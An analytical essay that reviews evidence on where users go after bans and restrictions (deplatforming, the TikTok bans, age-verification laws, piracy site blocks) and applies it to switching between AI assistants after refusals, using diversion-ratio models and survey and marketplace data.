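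The question matters because a site can look more extreme after a ban even if nobody's behaviour has changed. Suppose a community has 1,000 people. The 100 most committed each write ten posts a day, and 30% of those posts are hateful. The other 900 each write one post a day, and 5% of those posts are hateful. Together they write 1,900 posts a day, of which 345, or 18%, are hateful.

Suppose the platform now bans the community, and only the 100 committed members move to a new site. They still write 1,000 posts a day, 300 of them hateful. A researcher comparing the two sites will find that the average member posts five times as often and that the hateful share has risen from 18% to 30%. Yet none of the 100 members has changed their behavior, and there are 45 fewer hateful posts a day than before.

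Studies that follow individuals can avoid part of this problem. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues began with 322,397 people who had posted on Gab between 2016 and 2018. They searched for suspended Twitter and Reddit accounts with the same usernames, and trained a program to judge whether two accounts belonged to the same person. This identified 3,074 people suspended from Twitter and 5,216 from Reddit.

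The suspended Twitter and Reddit users both posted more often on Gab than they had before the suspension, but to far fewer people. The Twitter users averaged 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab. The paper's conclusion that suspended users become more toxic fits the Reddit users better than the Twitter users. About 60% of the Twitter users were slightly less toxic on Gab, while 20% were much more toxic.

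Many of the suspended Twitter users were already on Gab, so the suspension removed one of the two sites they were using rather than leading them to a new one. Among the 1,961 users whose dates Ali and colleagues could compare, 41% had joined Gab before their last recorded activity on Twitter.

The sample includes only people who moved to Gab, kept their username and posted there. It excludes anyone who gave up after the suspension or who opened an account but only read. The results therefore describe the most persistent users and can't show what share of suspended users moved. Without a comparison group, they also can't show how much these people would have posted if Twitter and Reddit hadn't suspended them.

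The best comparison group comes from Gettr, a Twitter-like site that opened in July 2021 and drew many people whom Twitter had suspended. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) studied verified Gettr users. Twitter had banned 454 of them, and 1,588 still had working Twitter accounts. Both groups had been interested enough in Gettr to join and get verified, wrote about similar subjects, and shared an audience.

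On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the users who still had Twitter accounts. The banned users also stayed longer. In January 2022 the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr, and many new users followed him. He criticised the site and quit ten days later, and many users left, including some who had been there since the start. But the banned users who had joined at the start did not leave any faster than before.

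The banned users seem to have moved their usual activity to Gettr, the only one of the two sites still open to them, rather than become more active. On an average day, 53% of them used Gettr, while 69% of the users who kept Twitter used Twitter. Mekacher and colleagues could not check this explanation directly, because tweets from banned accounts were no longer public.

"The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media" compared Gettr users who had been banned from Twitter with those who were active on both sites. The two groups' posts on Gettr were about equally toxic, with almost no increase over time. Users with both accounts were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with political opponents. Moving to a less moderated site therefore does not always make people's behaviour worse.

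Users who move to another platform after a ban can become more toxic. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compared posts by the same people on Reddit and on Voat after Reddit had banned two communities, GreatAwakening and FatPeopleHate. For most GreatAwakening members, about 20% of messages on Reddit were toxic, compared with almost 40% on Voat. New arrivals cannot explain the increase, because the study compared the same people on both platforms.

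Losing Reddit doesn't seem to explain the change well either. If resentment at being cut off were the cause, people who left Reddit completely should have changed more than people who kept using it. This was true for GreatAwakening, but in FatPeopleHate the people who stayed on Reddit changed more. The site is a more likely cause. Reddit's moderators may have deleted the worst messages or discouraged people from writing them. Mekacher and colleagues compare their results with those from Gab and similarly suggest that the effect on toxicity may depend more on which site people move to than on the ban. Similarly, a person who moves to an AI model that seldom refuses could get more harmful help from it without having become any more dangerous.

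Jeremy Blackburn, a researcher on the Gab study, expects the most worrying followers to be the ones who move. In Binghamton University's *Study shows users banned from social platforms go elsewhere with increased toxicity* (2021), he asks whether it is worse for many people to see such material or for a few to see a more extreme version. The answer depends on the kind of harm. The size of the audience probably matters most for a false rumour, so a fall from 7,764 followers to 167 is a large gain. But a small committed group may be enough to plan an attack. Misuse of an AI model is often closer to the planning case, because a person who wants help with a crime doesn't need an audience.

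### The closest substitute may be a mainstream site

The people in all these studies went to platforms like Gab because the mainstream platforms had banned the same people or content. When a restriction is unrelated to content, users have no special reason to look for a platform with looser rules.

India banned TikTok in June 2020, two weeks after a deadly border clash with China. The app had claimed more than 200 million users there a year earlier. Indian companies quickly released imitations, but YouTube and Instagram gained the most, according to The Star's *India's influencers still struggle years after TikTok ban* (2024). In the first year, people in India posted about six million short videos a day on Instagram and 2.5 million on Moj, an Indian app. *India's Tryst with TikTok*, from the Singapore research institute ISAS, similarly concludes that Moj, Josh and Roposo raised money from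 investors but did not succeed.

The Indian apps did well at first. Soon after the ban, IMPACT's *Time spent on Insta, ShareChat doubled after ban on Chinese apps* reported panel data from the research company Kantar. Time on the Indian app ShareChat had grown to 2.5 times its earlier level, slightly ahead of Instagram's 2.3 times, while time on YouTube was up 25%. YouTube was already the most popular video service in the country, so its gain may have been the largest in hours. None of these figures has a comparison group, and the ban came during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people were spending more time online. Still, a large, established service with a similar feature seems to have a lasting advantage, even if smaller rivals also gain in the first weeks.

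Users found a replacement for TikTok more easily than creators rebuilt their audiences. The choreographer Sahil Kumar had more than 1.5 million followers on TikTok and asked them to follow him to Instagram and YouTube. Four years later, he had just under 94,000 on Instagram, equal to about 6% of his TikTok following. People who had watched dancing on TikTok could find plenty of other dancers on Instagram. Such substitutes may also explain why attention to banned influencers can fall while their followers spend as much time online as before.

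Nepal's TikTok ban, which lasted from November 2023 to August 2024, had a similar result. Khatiwada, Ciuba and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Social Media*, surveyed 108 TikTok users just after the ban ended. More than 80% used Instagram both before and after the ban, so many had no need to join a new platform. On average, they agreed they had spent more time on platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and they reported little change in their total time on social media. Several said Facebook and Instagram had short videos much like TikTok's.

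Only 15 of the 108 respondents described a way round the ban. Six used a VPN, six changed their device's DNS settings, and three installed the app from outside the official store or used the website. These 15 lived in cities and had university degrees. The survey is small and relies on memory, but its results fit the Chinese evidence that few people evade a block when a good substitute is available.

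In January 2025, when a US ban on TikTok was about to take effect, many Americans joined RedNote, a Chinese social app. *Refugees of the Digital Space* (2025) found that these newcomers' posts surged when TikTok went offline and began to decline once it was partly back. From early April they settled at a low level, which suggests that only some of the newcomers stayed active. As with Gettr after Rogan left, people who could return to the service they preferred mostly stopped using the new one. A short interruption can therefore produce a rush to an unfamiliar service without moving many people there for good.

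## What happens when a rule restricts only the services that obey it?

Rules on pornography and piracy sites are a closer guide to AI restrictions than bans on influencers, whose followers want a particular person's posts, such as Donald Trump's. People looking for pornography or a pirated film mostly want a type of content, look for it alone and can open another site in seconds. The same is true of people who want an AI assistant to play a romantic partner or answer a question it refuses. When rules restrict pornography or piracy sites, some of the activity moves to services that ignore the rules. How much moves depends on how many competing services the rules reach and whether users have a legal option they are willing to accept.

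### One site obeyed, its rival did not

Since January 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that require pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the most visited of these sites, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked all visitors from almost every other state with such a law. XVideos, a large rival based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) measured the response to age-verification laws with Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each state. Over a law's first three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than expected without the law, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for "vpn" were 23.6% higher.

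The expected figures come from a method called synthetic control. No single state is a good match for Louisiana, so the method builds a match out of several. It chooses the weights wⱼ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σₜ (Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ)²

Yₜ is Louisiana's search level in week t before the law, and Yⱼₜ is the level in another state, j. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For Pornhub searches, the best mix was 31% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma, 15% Maryland, 15% Illinois and 13% Delaware, with small amounts of five other states. The estimated effect is the gap between Louisiana and this mix after the law. For all the states combined, the researchers used a related method that estimates the trends the states share and how strongly each state follows them. They also reran the analysis in other ways, producing 3,200 estimates. Every estimate that dated the change from the day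 a law took effect was in the expected direction.

Searches for Pornhub fell 51% while searches for XVideos rose 48.1%, but Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. If Pornhub began with 300 searches and XVideos with 100, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48. XVideos's gain therefore offset about a third of Pornhub's loss, and combined searches for the two sites fell.

Searches are only a rough guide to visits. People who use a bookmark or type in an address don't search, and Google places VPN users wherever their VPN connects. Worldwide, weekly searches for the two sites rise and fall with their traffic (correlations of 0.84 and 0.81), but searches and traffic can change by very different amounts. After Britain introduced age checks in 2025, Pornhub claimed that its British visitors had fallen by 77%, while Google searches for it had fallen by almost half, according to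 the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured browsing time using Comscore's records for about 550,000 Americans from 2022 to 2024. The records use each person's registered location, so people are counted in the right state even when they use a VPN. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare states where Pornhub had shut down with states where it had not, and estimated what happened to every 100 hours that people used to spend on the 25 biggest pornography sites.

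| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| It was already on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| It continued on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| It moved to sites without restrictions | 10 |
| It stopped | 10 |

People spent half of their time on sites that ignored the laws, so the laws did not affect that half. The restricted sites lost 20 hours, and half of those went to rivals. This is larger than the share estimated from search data, partly because Lang and colleagues counted only one rival, and some people went to another large site, XNXX.

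Brown and colleagues inferred the VPN figure. Their records don't show when someone is using a VPN, so they counted any remaining time on restricted sites as evasion. Some of that time must have come from people looking at the notice announcing the block or legally passing an age check elsewhere, though the researchers argue that these add little. The records also exclude private browsing, which many people use for pornography.

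Evasion on this scale affects the comparison with AI, because a VPN can get round a national block on an assistant but not a refusal that applies everywhere. A refused user has to reword the request, go elsewhere or give up. The share who go elsewhere could therefore be higher than it was for Pornhub, unless rewording works as well as a VPN does.

People who left mostly moved to other popular services. Brown and colleagues found that almost all the time that shifted went to XVideos and XNXX, already the second and third most visited pornography sites. They found no meaningful shift to more than 200,000 smaller sites. India's TikTok users likewise went mainly to YouTube and Instagram. If AI users behave the same way, most will try a well-known assistant with looser rules before they look for an obscure uncensored model.

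Pornhub has also restricted content rather than visitors, which is closer to an assistant's refusal. After a newspaper article about child abuse material, it removed every video posted by unverified uploaders. Brown and colleagues cite a study of website traffic which found that the removal also sent people to competing sites.

### When more of the market has to comply

Britain's Online Safety Act has required age checks on sites that allow pornography since July 2025, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine foreign companies. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had checks, including all of the top ten, and ten more blocked British visitors, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026).

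Ofcom estimates that daily UK visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. That is far more than the 10% fall in time spent on such sites in the United States, plausibly because all the biggest sites complied in the UK. But one figure counts visitors and the other measures time. Ofcom also had no comparison country, and its data miss people who switched on a VPN before they started browsing. The number of people using VPN apps each day rose from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million. Many of them may have had other reasons, but some of the visitors missing from Ofcom's estimate probably still used the sites through a VPN.

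Some visitors moved to sites without checks. Of 17 such sites that Ofcom followed, ten gained traffic, and one went from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. The number of top-100 sites with checks has been falling since January 2026, because sites without checks have grown more popular and replaced some of them. Measurements taken in the first months of a rule can therefore understate how many visitors will move to sites without checks. In response, Ofcom has opened investigations into the providers of 88 sites, and 73% of those sites have since added checks or blocked British users.

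A regulator can't easily enforce age checks across a market this large. The top ten sites account for only about a fifth of British visitors to adult sites, and checks are much rarer on small sites than on large ones. Users can easily find unchecked sites. In May 2026, a third of the first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors.

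Film piracy offers a more direct comparison between restricting one service and restricting many. British courts have repeatedly ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines a 2012 block on a single dominant site, The Pirate Bay, and a 2014 block on 53 sites. The 2014 block reduced piracy among the affected users and raised their use of legal subscription services by 7% to 12%. The 2012 block did not increase legal use, and people made more visits to other piracy sites and to VPN sites.

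Danaher and colleagues explain the difference by the effort of finding a new site and learning to use it. A user who loses one site can easily find another, but when 53 are blocked together, they may try several dead links before finding one that works, and a subscription starts to seem like less trouble. The 2014 block changed behaviour even though some piracy sites stayed open, so a restriction doesn't have to cover every substitute to have an effect. By this reasoning, uniform moderation rules across the main AI assistants should send fewer people to unsafe models than a refusal by one company does.

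The evidence behind the 2014 result is fairly good. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016), an earlier report on the same block, used monthly data on over 50,000 British internet users to compare heavier and lighter users of the blocked sites. The evidence for the contrast with 2012 is weaker, because legal streaming was also more established in Britain by 2014, so people who lost The Pirate Bay in 2012 had less to switch to.

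The work also comes from a research centre that receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which has an interest in the findings. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2015) disclosed the gifts in an earlier version and said the association had no control over the research. Another group found no significant change in legal viewing after widespread blocks and reported that some users had learned to get round them, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*. A later study led by Danaher again found a rise in legal use, but it covered only a few months, and Danaher acknowledges that it can't show whether the change lasts (TorrentFreak, *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*).

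### A legal option has to be one that people want

The film pirates who changed their behaviour had a legal alternative in subscription services, which cost money but had films that people wanted to watch.

Pornhub stayed open in Louisiana, where adults can use it legally by passing an age check. The state's system tells a site only that the visitor is over 18, which protects privacy better than uploading a passport does. Even so, searches for Pornhub in Louisiana fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale. The average fall was 34 points across all the states Lang and colleagues studied, and Pornhub had closed completely in most of them. Searches for VPNs rose only briefly in Louisiana. One state is limited evidence, but having to prove their age seems to have put many people off almost as much as a complete block would have.

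Among British survey respondents who use online pornography and had chosen not to prove their age, 96% gave a concern about personal data as a reason. An AI company that offers restricted features only to users who verify their identity could meet the same objection.

Children cannot legally use these sites, and in Australia younger teenagers are now in the same position on social media. Since 10 December 2025, the main platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and a parent of each. After three months, the share of teenagers using social media had fallen from 86% to 81%, and the share with their own account from 52% to 42%, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. About half of those still using the platforms said nobody had checked their age.

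The Next Web attributes a rise in Reddit use to teenagers moving there. But Reddit is among the platforms eSafety is investigating for possible breaches of the ban, so these teenagers would have moved from one restricted service to another.

*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Australian teenagers in March and April and found that 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the country's social media ban. By June only 6% were, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*. Teenagers got round the ban with false birthdates, VPNs and relatives' accounts. On average, they said about two-thirds of their peers would have to leave before they would leave too. Half of those in the June survey had left at least one platform and come back when they saw that most others were still there.

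Most of these teenagers evaded the ban to stay where their friends were, so a small unregulated app would have been a poor substitute even with every feature of Instagram. Someone who uses a chatbot alone doesn't leave friends behind by switching, so a ban on AI companions for teenagers could lead to less evasion than Australia's ban and more movement to other apps. False birthdates would still work as well on a chatbot that doesn't check them as they did on social media.

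### Less use is not the same as less harm

None of these studies measured whether people were better or worse off. The ten hours in every hundred that moved from restricted sites to XVideos and similar sites might have been harmless, or might have exposed people to worse material than they would have seen on Pornhub. Ofcom cites a legal association's warning that sites without checks can carry pirated or illegal content, but neither traffic nor search figures show what people watched.

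The American studies can't show how the laws affected the children they were meant to protect, because Google Trends does not separate users by age and Comscore's panel contains only adults. Brown and colleagues found two indirect clues, which conflict. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44 and seemed to use VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers would also get around the laws. But on desktop computers, pornography use fell more in homes with children than in homes without them, which suggests that some children had stopped using it.

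Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 British children aged 8 to 14 after the age checks began. In a month, 8% visited a pornography site. About half of these children went only to sites with age checks, and most visits lasted under ten seconds, so many probably saw only a request to prove their age. The other half, 4% of all the children, reached at least one site without checks. Ofcom changed its methods between this round and the one before the checks, so it can't say whether these figures are an improvement.

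Only five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. One of them, a 14-year-old boy, spent 26 minutes on pornography sites in the first round, all of it on Pornhub. In the second, he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one that had no checks. The restriction seems to have moved him from Pornhub to services with fewer safeguards. But he is only one child, and children may look for more pornography as they get older anyway. Ofcom's software recorded which sites he opened and for how long, but not what he saw there.

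## How easily do people switch between AI models?

Most people who use AI assistants have tried more than one, and opening another takes a minute. Far fewer split their tasks among several, and habit, subscriptions and stored conversations discourage people from leaving the assistant they know. There is less evidence on what they would use instead if they lost access to it. Most of it concerns software developers, who seem to replace a closed model with another closed model much more readily than with an open-weight one.

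People can switch AI assistants without anyone else moving with them, whereas an influencer's followers need the influencer to move and teenagers on social media need their friends to. Chatbot use is also private, so trying a disreputable chatbot is less likely to embarrass someone than posting on Gab under their real name.

### Trying a second assistant and relying on it

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an assistant in the previous month. Zou, who works at a company called Profound, recruited them online in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the age and education of American AI users. Four in five had tried a second assistant. In the month before the survey, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both.

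Relying on several assistants is less common. Zou asked people which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, including coding, personal advice and companionship. Only about 43% named different assistants for different tasks.

Enthusiasts use even more assistants. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Awan, Munaf and Noor collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through Reddit communities about technology and through professional networks. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers on this point, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months and 52.9% had used at least three. Nearly 80% of the respondents used AI daily, so the results are weak evidence about casual users.

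Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, since a user can open another browser tab. But their survey did not measure those costs, and someone who uses three assistants may still find it hard to give up their main one. In Zou's survey, every group rated habit as a reason for their choice at 3.3 out of 5 or higher on average, with the lowest rating from people who mainly used Claude.

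Stored memory may also discourage people from switching. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that people who leave an assistant must teach the next one their preferences from scratch, and that the loss is also emotional when the conversations were intimate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents could do the practical work of moving between services. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how many people stay for these reasons.

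Among ChatGPT users, 25% pay for their own plan and 7% have one through work or school. For Microsoft's Copilot, the figures are 8% and 20%. An employer that permits only Copilot can control what staff use for work, but has much less control over what they use on their own phones.

All of these obstacles discourage people from leaving an assistant more than from trying a second one. A ChatGPT subscriber who takes one refused request to a free rival keeps their subscription, their saved conversations and their habit of using ChatGPT.

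### Where would lost users go?

Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, define the diversion ratio for customers who leave after a price rise, but the same calculation works when a product gets worse or disappears:

Diversion from A to B = users who leave A for B ÷ all users who leave A

Nobody has published this ratio for people who lose access to an assistant, so any figure has to come from a model of how people choose. The simplest is the plain logit model, in which lost users spread over the remaining options in proportion to their existing shares:

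Diversion from A to B = B's share ÷ (1 − A's share)

In a hypothetical market, 50% of people use a restricted assistant, 30% use other closed assistants, 10% use open-weight models, and 10% use no AI. If the restricted assistant disappeared, under the formula 20% of its users would move to open-weight models (0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.20), 60% would move to other closed assistants, and 20% would stop using AI.

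The same formula can be applied to the shares in Zou's survey. If ChatGPT disappeared and all its main users chose another assistant, they would divide as follows:

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Predicted share of ChatGPT's main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | – |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 61% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 17% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 10% |
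| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek | 9.7% | 0.6% | 1% |

The rest would go to Meta AI, Perplexity and smaller services. On this calculation, very few people would end up with DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, or with Grok, which some users choose for its looser rules. But the survey covered eight general-purpose assistants and no specialist role-play apps, so it can't show how many people would move to role-play apps.

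The shares should also be for the restricted activity. Claude is the main assistant for 7% of users overall, but for 33% of those who use AI for coding. ChatGPT has 39% of coding users, Gemini has 15%, and smaller services have the remaining 13%. If Claude stopped helping with code, then under the formula 19% of its coding users (13 ÷ 67) would move to the smaller services. With overall shares, the result would be about 10%. The difference could be larger for sexual role-play or hacking, where the leading assistants already refuse many requests and specialist services probably have a larger share.

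Plain logit ignores how similar the options are. Someone who loses ChatGPT probably sees Gemini as a closer replacement than a model they would have to download and run. A nested logit model allows for this by sorting the options into groups, called nests, and letting people switch more readily within a group than between groups. The strength of this preference is set by a number called σ (sigma). At 0 the groups make no difference, and as σ approaches 1 people almost never leave their group.

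In the invented market, the two kinds of closed assistant form one group with 80% of users. Open-weight models and using no AI each form a group of their own, with 10% each. When the restricted assistant disappears, the closed group keeps only the other closed assistants, which had 30 of its 80 points. The group's pull on users falls from 80 to:

80 × (30 ÷ 80)^(1 − σ)

With σ at 0, the remaining closed assistants have a combined pull of 30, as in plain logit. With σ at 0.5, their pull is 49, because many people who liked the lost assistant liked closed assistants in general and are nearly as happy with another. The three groups' pulls then add up to 69 (49 + 10 + 10), so open-weight models get 10 ÷ 69, or 14.5%, of the market. They gain 4.5 of the 50 points that the restricted assistant lost, so the diversion ratio is 9%, compared with 20% under plain logit.

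### Developers mostly switch within the open or closed group

The best estimate of how separate the two groups are comes from the marketplace OpenRouter. Unlike people who use a chatbot app, its customers pay for each token, can compare prices directly, and can change models without signing up with another company. They should therefore be the users most likely to treat models as interchangeable.

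Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a study from New York University's Stern School of Business, used weekly data on 53 models from August 2025 to February 2026. Prices for individual models hardly ever changed, which made it impossible to see how customers react to a price change. Lisk therefore combined each company's models into up to three products (flagship, balanced and value), whose average prices did move. This gave 20 products, to which Lisk fitted a nested logit model with one group for open models and one for closed:

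ln(sⱼₜ) − ln(s₀ₜ) = α ln(pⱼₜ) + σ ln(sⱼ|g,ₜ) + βXⱼₜ + δₜ + ξⱼₜ

Here sⱼₜ is product j's share of the market in week t, and s₀ₜ is the share of AI use outside these products. The product's price is pⱼₜ, and sⱼ|g,ₜ is its share of its own group. X covers other features, such as people's ratings of the models' answers, δₜ covers anything that affected all products that week, and ξⱼₜ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient α measures how strongly price affects demand.

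Popular products may cost more because they are popular, which would distort a simple comparison of price and use. To reduce this problem, Lisk used only the part of the price differences predictable from the number and quality of competing products.

The estimate of σ was 0.78, which is high. When one product's price rose by 1%, use of another product in the same group rose by 0.126% on average, while use of a product in the other group rose by 0.008%. Substitution was about 14.9 times as strong within a group as across groups (95% confidence interval 10.3 to 49.3). If σ were 0.78 in the invented market, fewer than 4% of the lost users would move to open-weight models.

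The figure of 14.9 compares percentage changes, and a 1% rise adds more users to a large product than to a small one. The figure therefore does not mean that 15 users choose a closed model for every one who chooses an open-weight model. Conlon and Mortimer give an example in which a rival with 35% of a market gains more customers than a rival with 10%, even though the larger rival's percentage response is only a third as large.

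The exact ratio is also uncertain for reasons the confidence interval doesn't cover. Lisk's robustness tables give 13.4 for what appears to be the same calculation. More importantly, OpenRouter has no data on how much people use AI elsewhere, so Lisk assumed that half the market was outside the data. Assuming a third instead barely changes the result, but assuming 60% raises the ratio to 52, and assuming two-thirds gives an impossible value of σ. The finding that developers switch more within groups than across them seems more reliable than any particular ratio.

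Low prices alone have not made open-weight models dominant, which fits this finding. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45%, then fell back to 25% by December. The rise shows that developers can adopt open models quickly when good ones appear. By July 2026, Axios reported, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight. Lisk's data end five months earlier, and the barrier between the groups may have weakened since.

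The bigger problem is that Lisk studied prices rather than refusals. Conlon and Mortimer show that the reason for leaving affects who leaves. In one car sales dataset, the estimated share of lost buyers who bought no car was about 30% lower when a car model became unavailable than when its price rose slightly. A price rise on an AI model mainly drives away people who care about cost, while a ban on sexual role-play drives away people who want it, and their second choices may be very different from the average developer's.

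Grouping models into "open" and "closed" may also be wrong for those people. Someone whose request Claude has refused may care only whether the next model will answer. If so, a permissive closed model and an uncensored open-weight one are close substitutes. A nested logit that groups AI models by strictness, which nobody has estimated, would then predict more switching to uncensored models than plain logit does.

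A content rule can also attract users, since some parents and employers may prefer a stricter assistant. Conlon and Mortimer's method assumes that nobody sees the change as an improvement, which is reasonable for a price rise but may be wrong for a content rule. If some people joined while others left, the net fall in users would understate how many left because of the rule.

### New models often add use without replacing the old

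New model releases also show which models people treat as substitutes. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) examined releases using daily OpenRouter data on 249 models from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of the previous version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped at once. Use of the rival models that Fradkin examined did not visibly change, so developers seem to have replaced the older Claude model with the newer one.

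By contrast, when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, it soon became more popular than any of the competing models in the comparison, but none of them lost use. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly with no obvious loss for its rivals. Fradkin takes this as evidence that some new models expand the market. A permissive AI model could likewise gain use without taking it from existing models.

Fradkin compared trends before and after each release, without a comparison group. During these three months, OpenRouter's total traffic grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion. A rival could have lost customers to Gemini and gained as many new ones, so its usage would look flat. Some of Gemini's new users may also have come from services outside OpenRouter. The early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was free, so its use is weak evidence of what people would do with a paid model.

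The study also found that popular apps use a mix of models. Users of the coding tools Cline and Roo Code relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. SillyTavern, an app for chatting with fictional characters, got most of its answers from DeepSeek and Claude, one open-weight and one closed. The boundary between the two groups may therefore be weaker for role-play than Lisk's average suggests. But these figures are totals for each app, so they don't distinguish people who switch between Claude and DeepSeek from people who use only one of them.

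Demirer and colleagues, whose study replaced Fradkin's, have better evidence because Microsoft's Azure cloud service records what each firm uses. In mid-2023, more than three-quarters of firms used only one model in a given month. By mid-2025, this had fallen to slightly more than half. Most firms that used several models still did over 90% of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of these firms were trying models out rather than depending on several.

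Azure data may misrepresent how firms choose between AI companies, though. Almost all the widely used models Azure offered in this period came from OpenAI, so a firm using several models may have been using several versions of GPT. A firm that used only one model on Azure could also have been using Claude through another provider.

Developers who use an open-weight model can also keep the model and switch to another company that hosts it. In late 2025, 14 open models on OpenRouter each had at least ten hosts. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when one host raised its price by 1%, use of the model through that host fell by about 1.1%, although some of this drop reflects OpenRouter automatically sending requests to cheaper hosts. If one host adds a safety filter, a developer may be able to get the same model without the filter from another. Someone who loses access to a closed model has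 far fewer other places to get it.

### Do ordinary users choose an assistant for its rules?

People who use a chatbot app usually pay a fixed monthly fee or nothing, so token prices do not affect them. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if their plan cost 25% more. Thirty said they would keep it, 15 would move to a cheaper plan, 14 would switch to a competitor, and 10 would stop using AI tools entirely.

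Of the 24 who would leave, 58% would switch to a competitor (the diversion ratio to all competitors combined) and 42% would give up AI. The 42% figure is hard to believe, because most people in the group already use several assistants, many of them free. Some of those who said they would give up AI may have meant that they would stop paying for it. The survey also had far too few respondents to show which competitors people would choose.

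The survey's questions about why people chose each assistant are more relevant to restrictions. Users rated nine possible reasons from 1 to 5, including "censorship/content policy alignment". The top reason was different for each of the main services:

| Assistant | Highest-rated reason | Average rating | Users who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Design of the interface | 4.06 | 139 |
| DeepSeek | Recommendation by other people | 4.02 | 41 |
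| Claude | Suitability for work | 3.84 | 45 |
| Grok | Content policy | 3.69 | 26 |

Grok was the only assistant that users chose mainly for its content policy. Awan and colleagues infer that it attracts people who find other assistants too restrictive. That is plausible, but only 26 people answered, and a user could rate content policy highly because they like the political leaning of an assistant's answers.

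Content rules annoy a minority of enthusiasts. When the survey asked for the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models, 26 of 170 answers (15%) concerned censorship, such as refusals and blocks on creative writing. Only invented facts came up more often, in 38 answers. These counts are rough because Awan and colleagues sorted the answers themselves, partly by keyword and with no independent check.

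Annoyance has not led many people to make Grok their main assistant. In Zou's more representative sample, only 1.8% had done so, but 19.9% had used Grok in the past month. These recent users already know how to reach an assistant with a reputation for looser rules, and could use it for a single request without changing anything else they do.

Zou's survey also asked which assistant people would use for each task if their main one were unavailable. When two shops want to merge, Britain's competition authority similarly asks customers where they would go if their usual shop closed. Zou reports that substitution is concentrated in particular tasks, but not what share of users would go to each rival. Those shares would give a direct estimate of diversion among ordinary users.

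## Do refusals drive users to other models?

People strongly prefer getting an answer to being refused, and with some models a refusal makes them more likely to end the conversation. Those who continue mostly keep asking the same model for the same answer. No published study has followed people from one AI service to another after a refusal, so nobody knows how many switch.

### How much do people dislike refusals?

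Chatbot Arena is a free website where a person enters a prompt, sees answers from two models side by side, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, leaving out longer conversations so that each vote concerned a single pair of answers.

Pasch separated ethical refusals, where the model declines because the request seems unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, from technical refusals, where it lacks the ability or information to answer. For example, a model without internet access can't give today's gold price. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest. The program also had a category for disclaimers, which are answers that attempt the task but mention a concern or limitation. It chose the right category for 88% of the labelled answers held back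 from training.

| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

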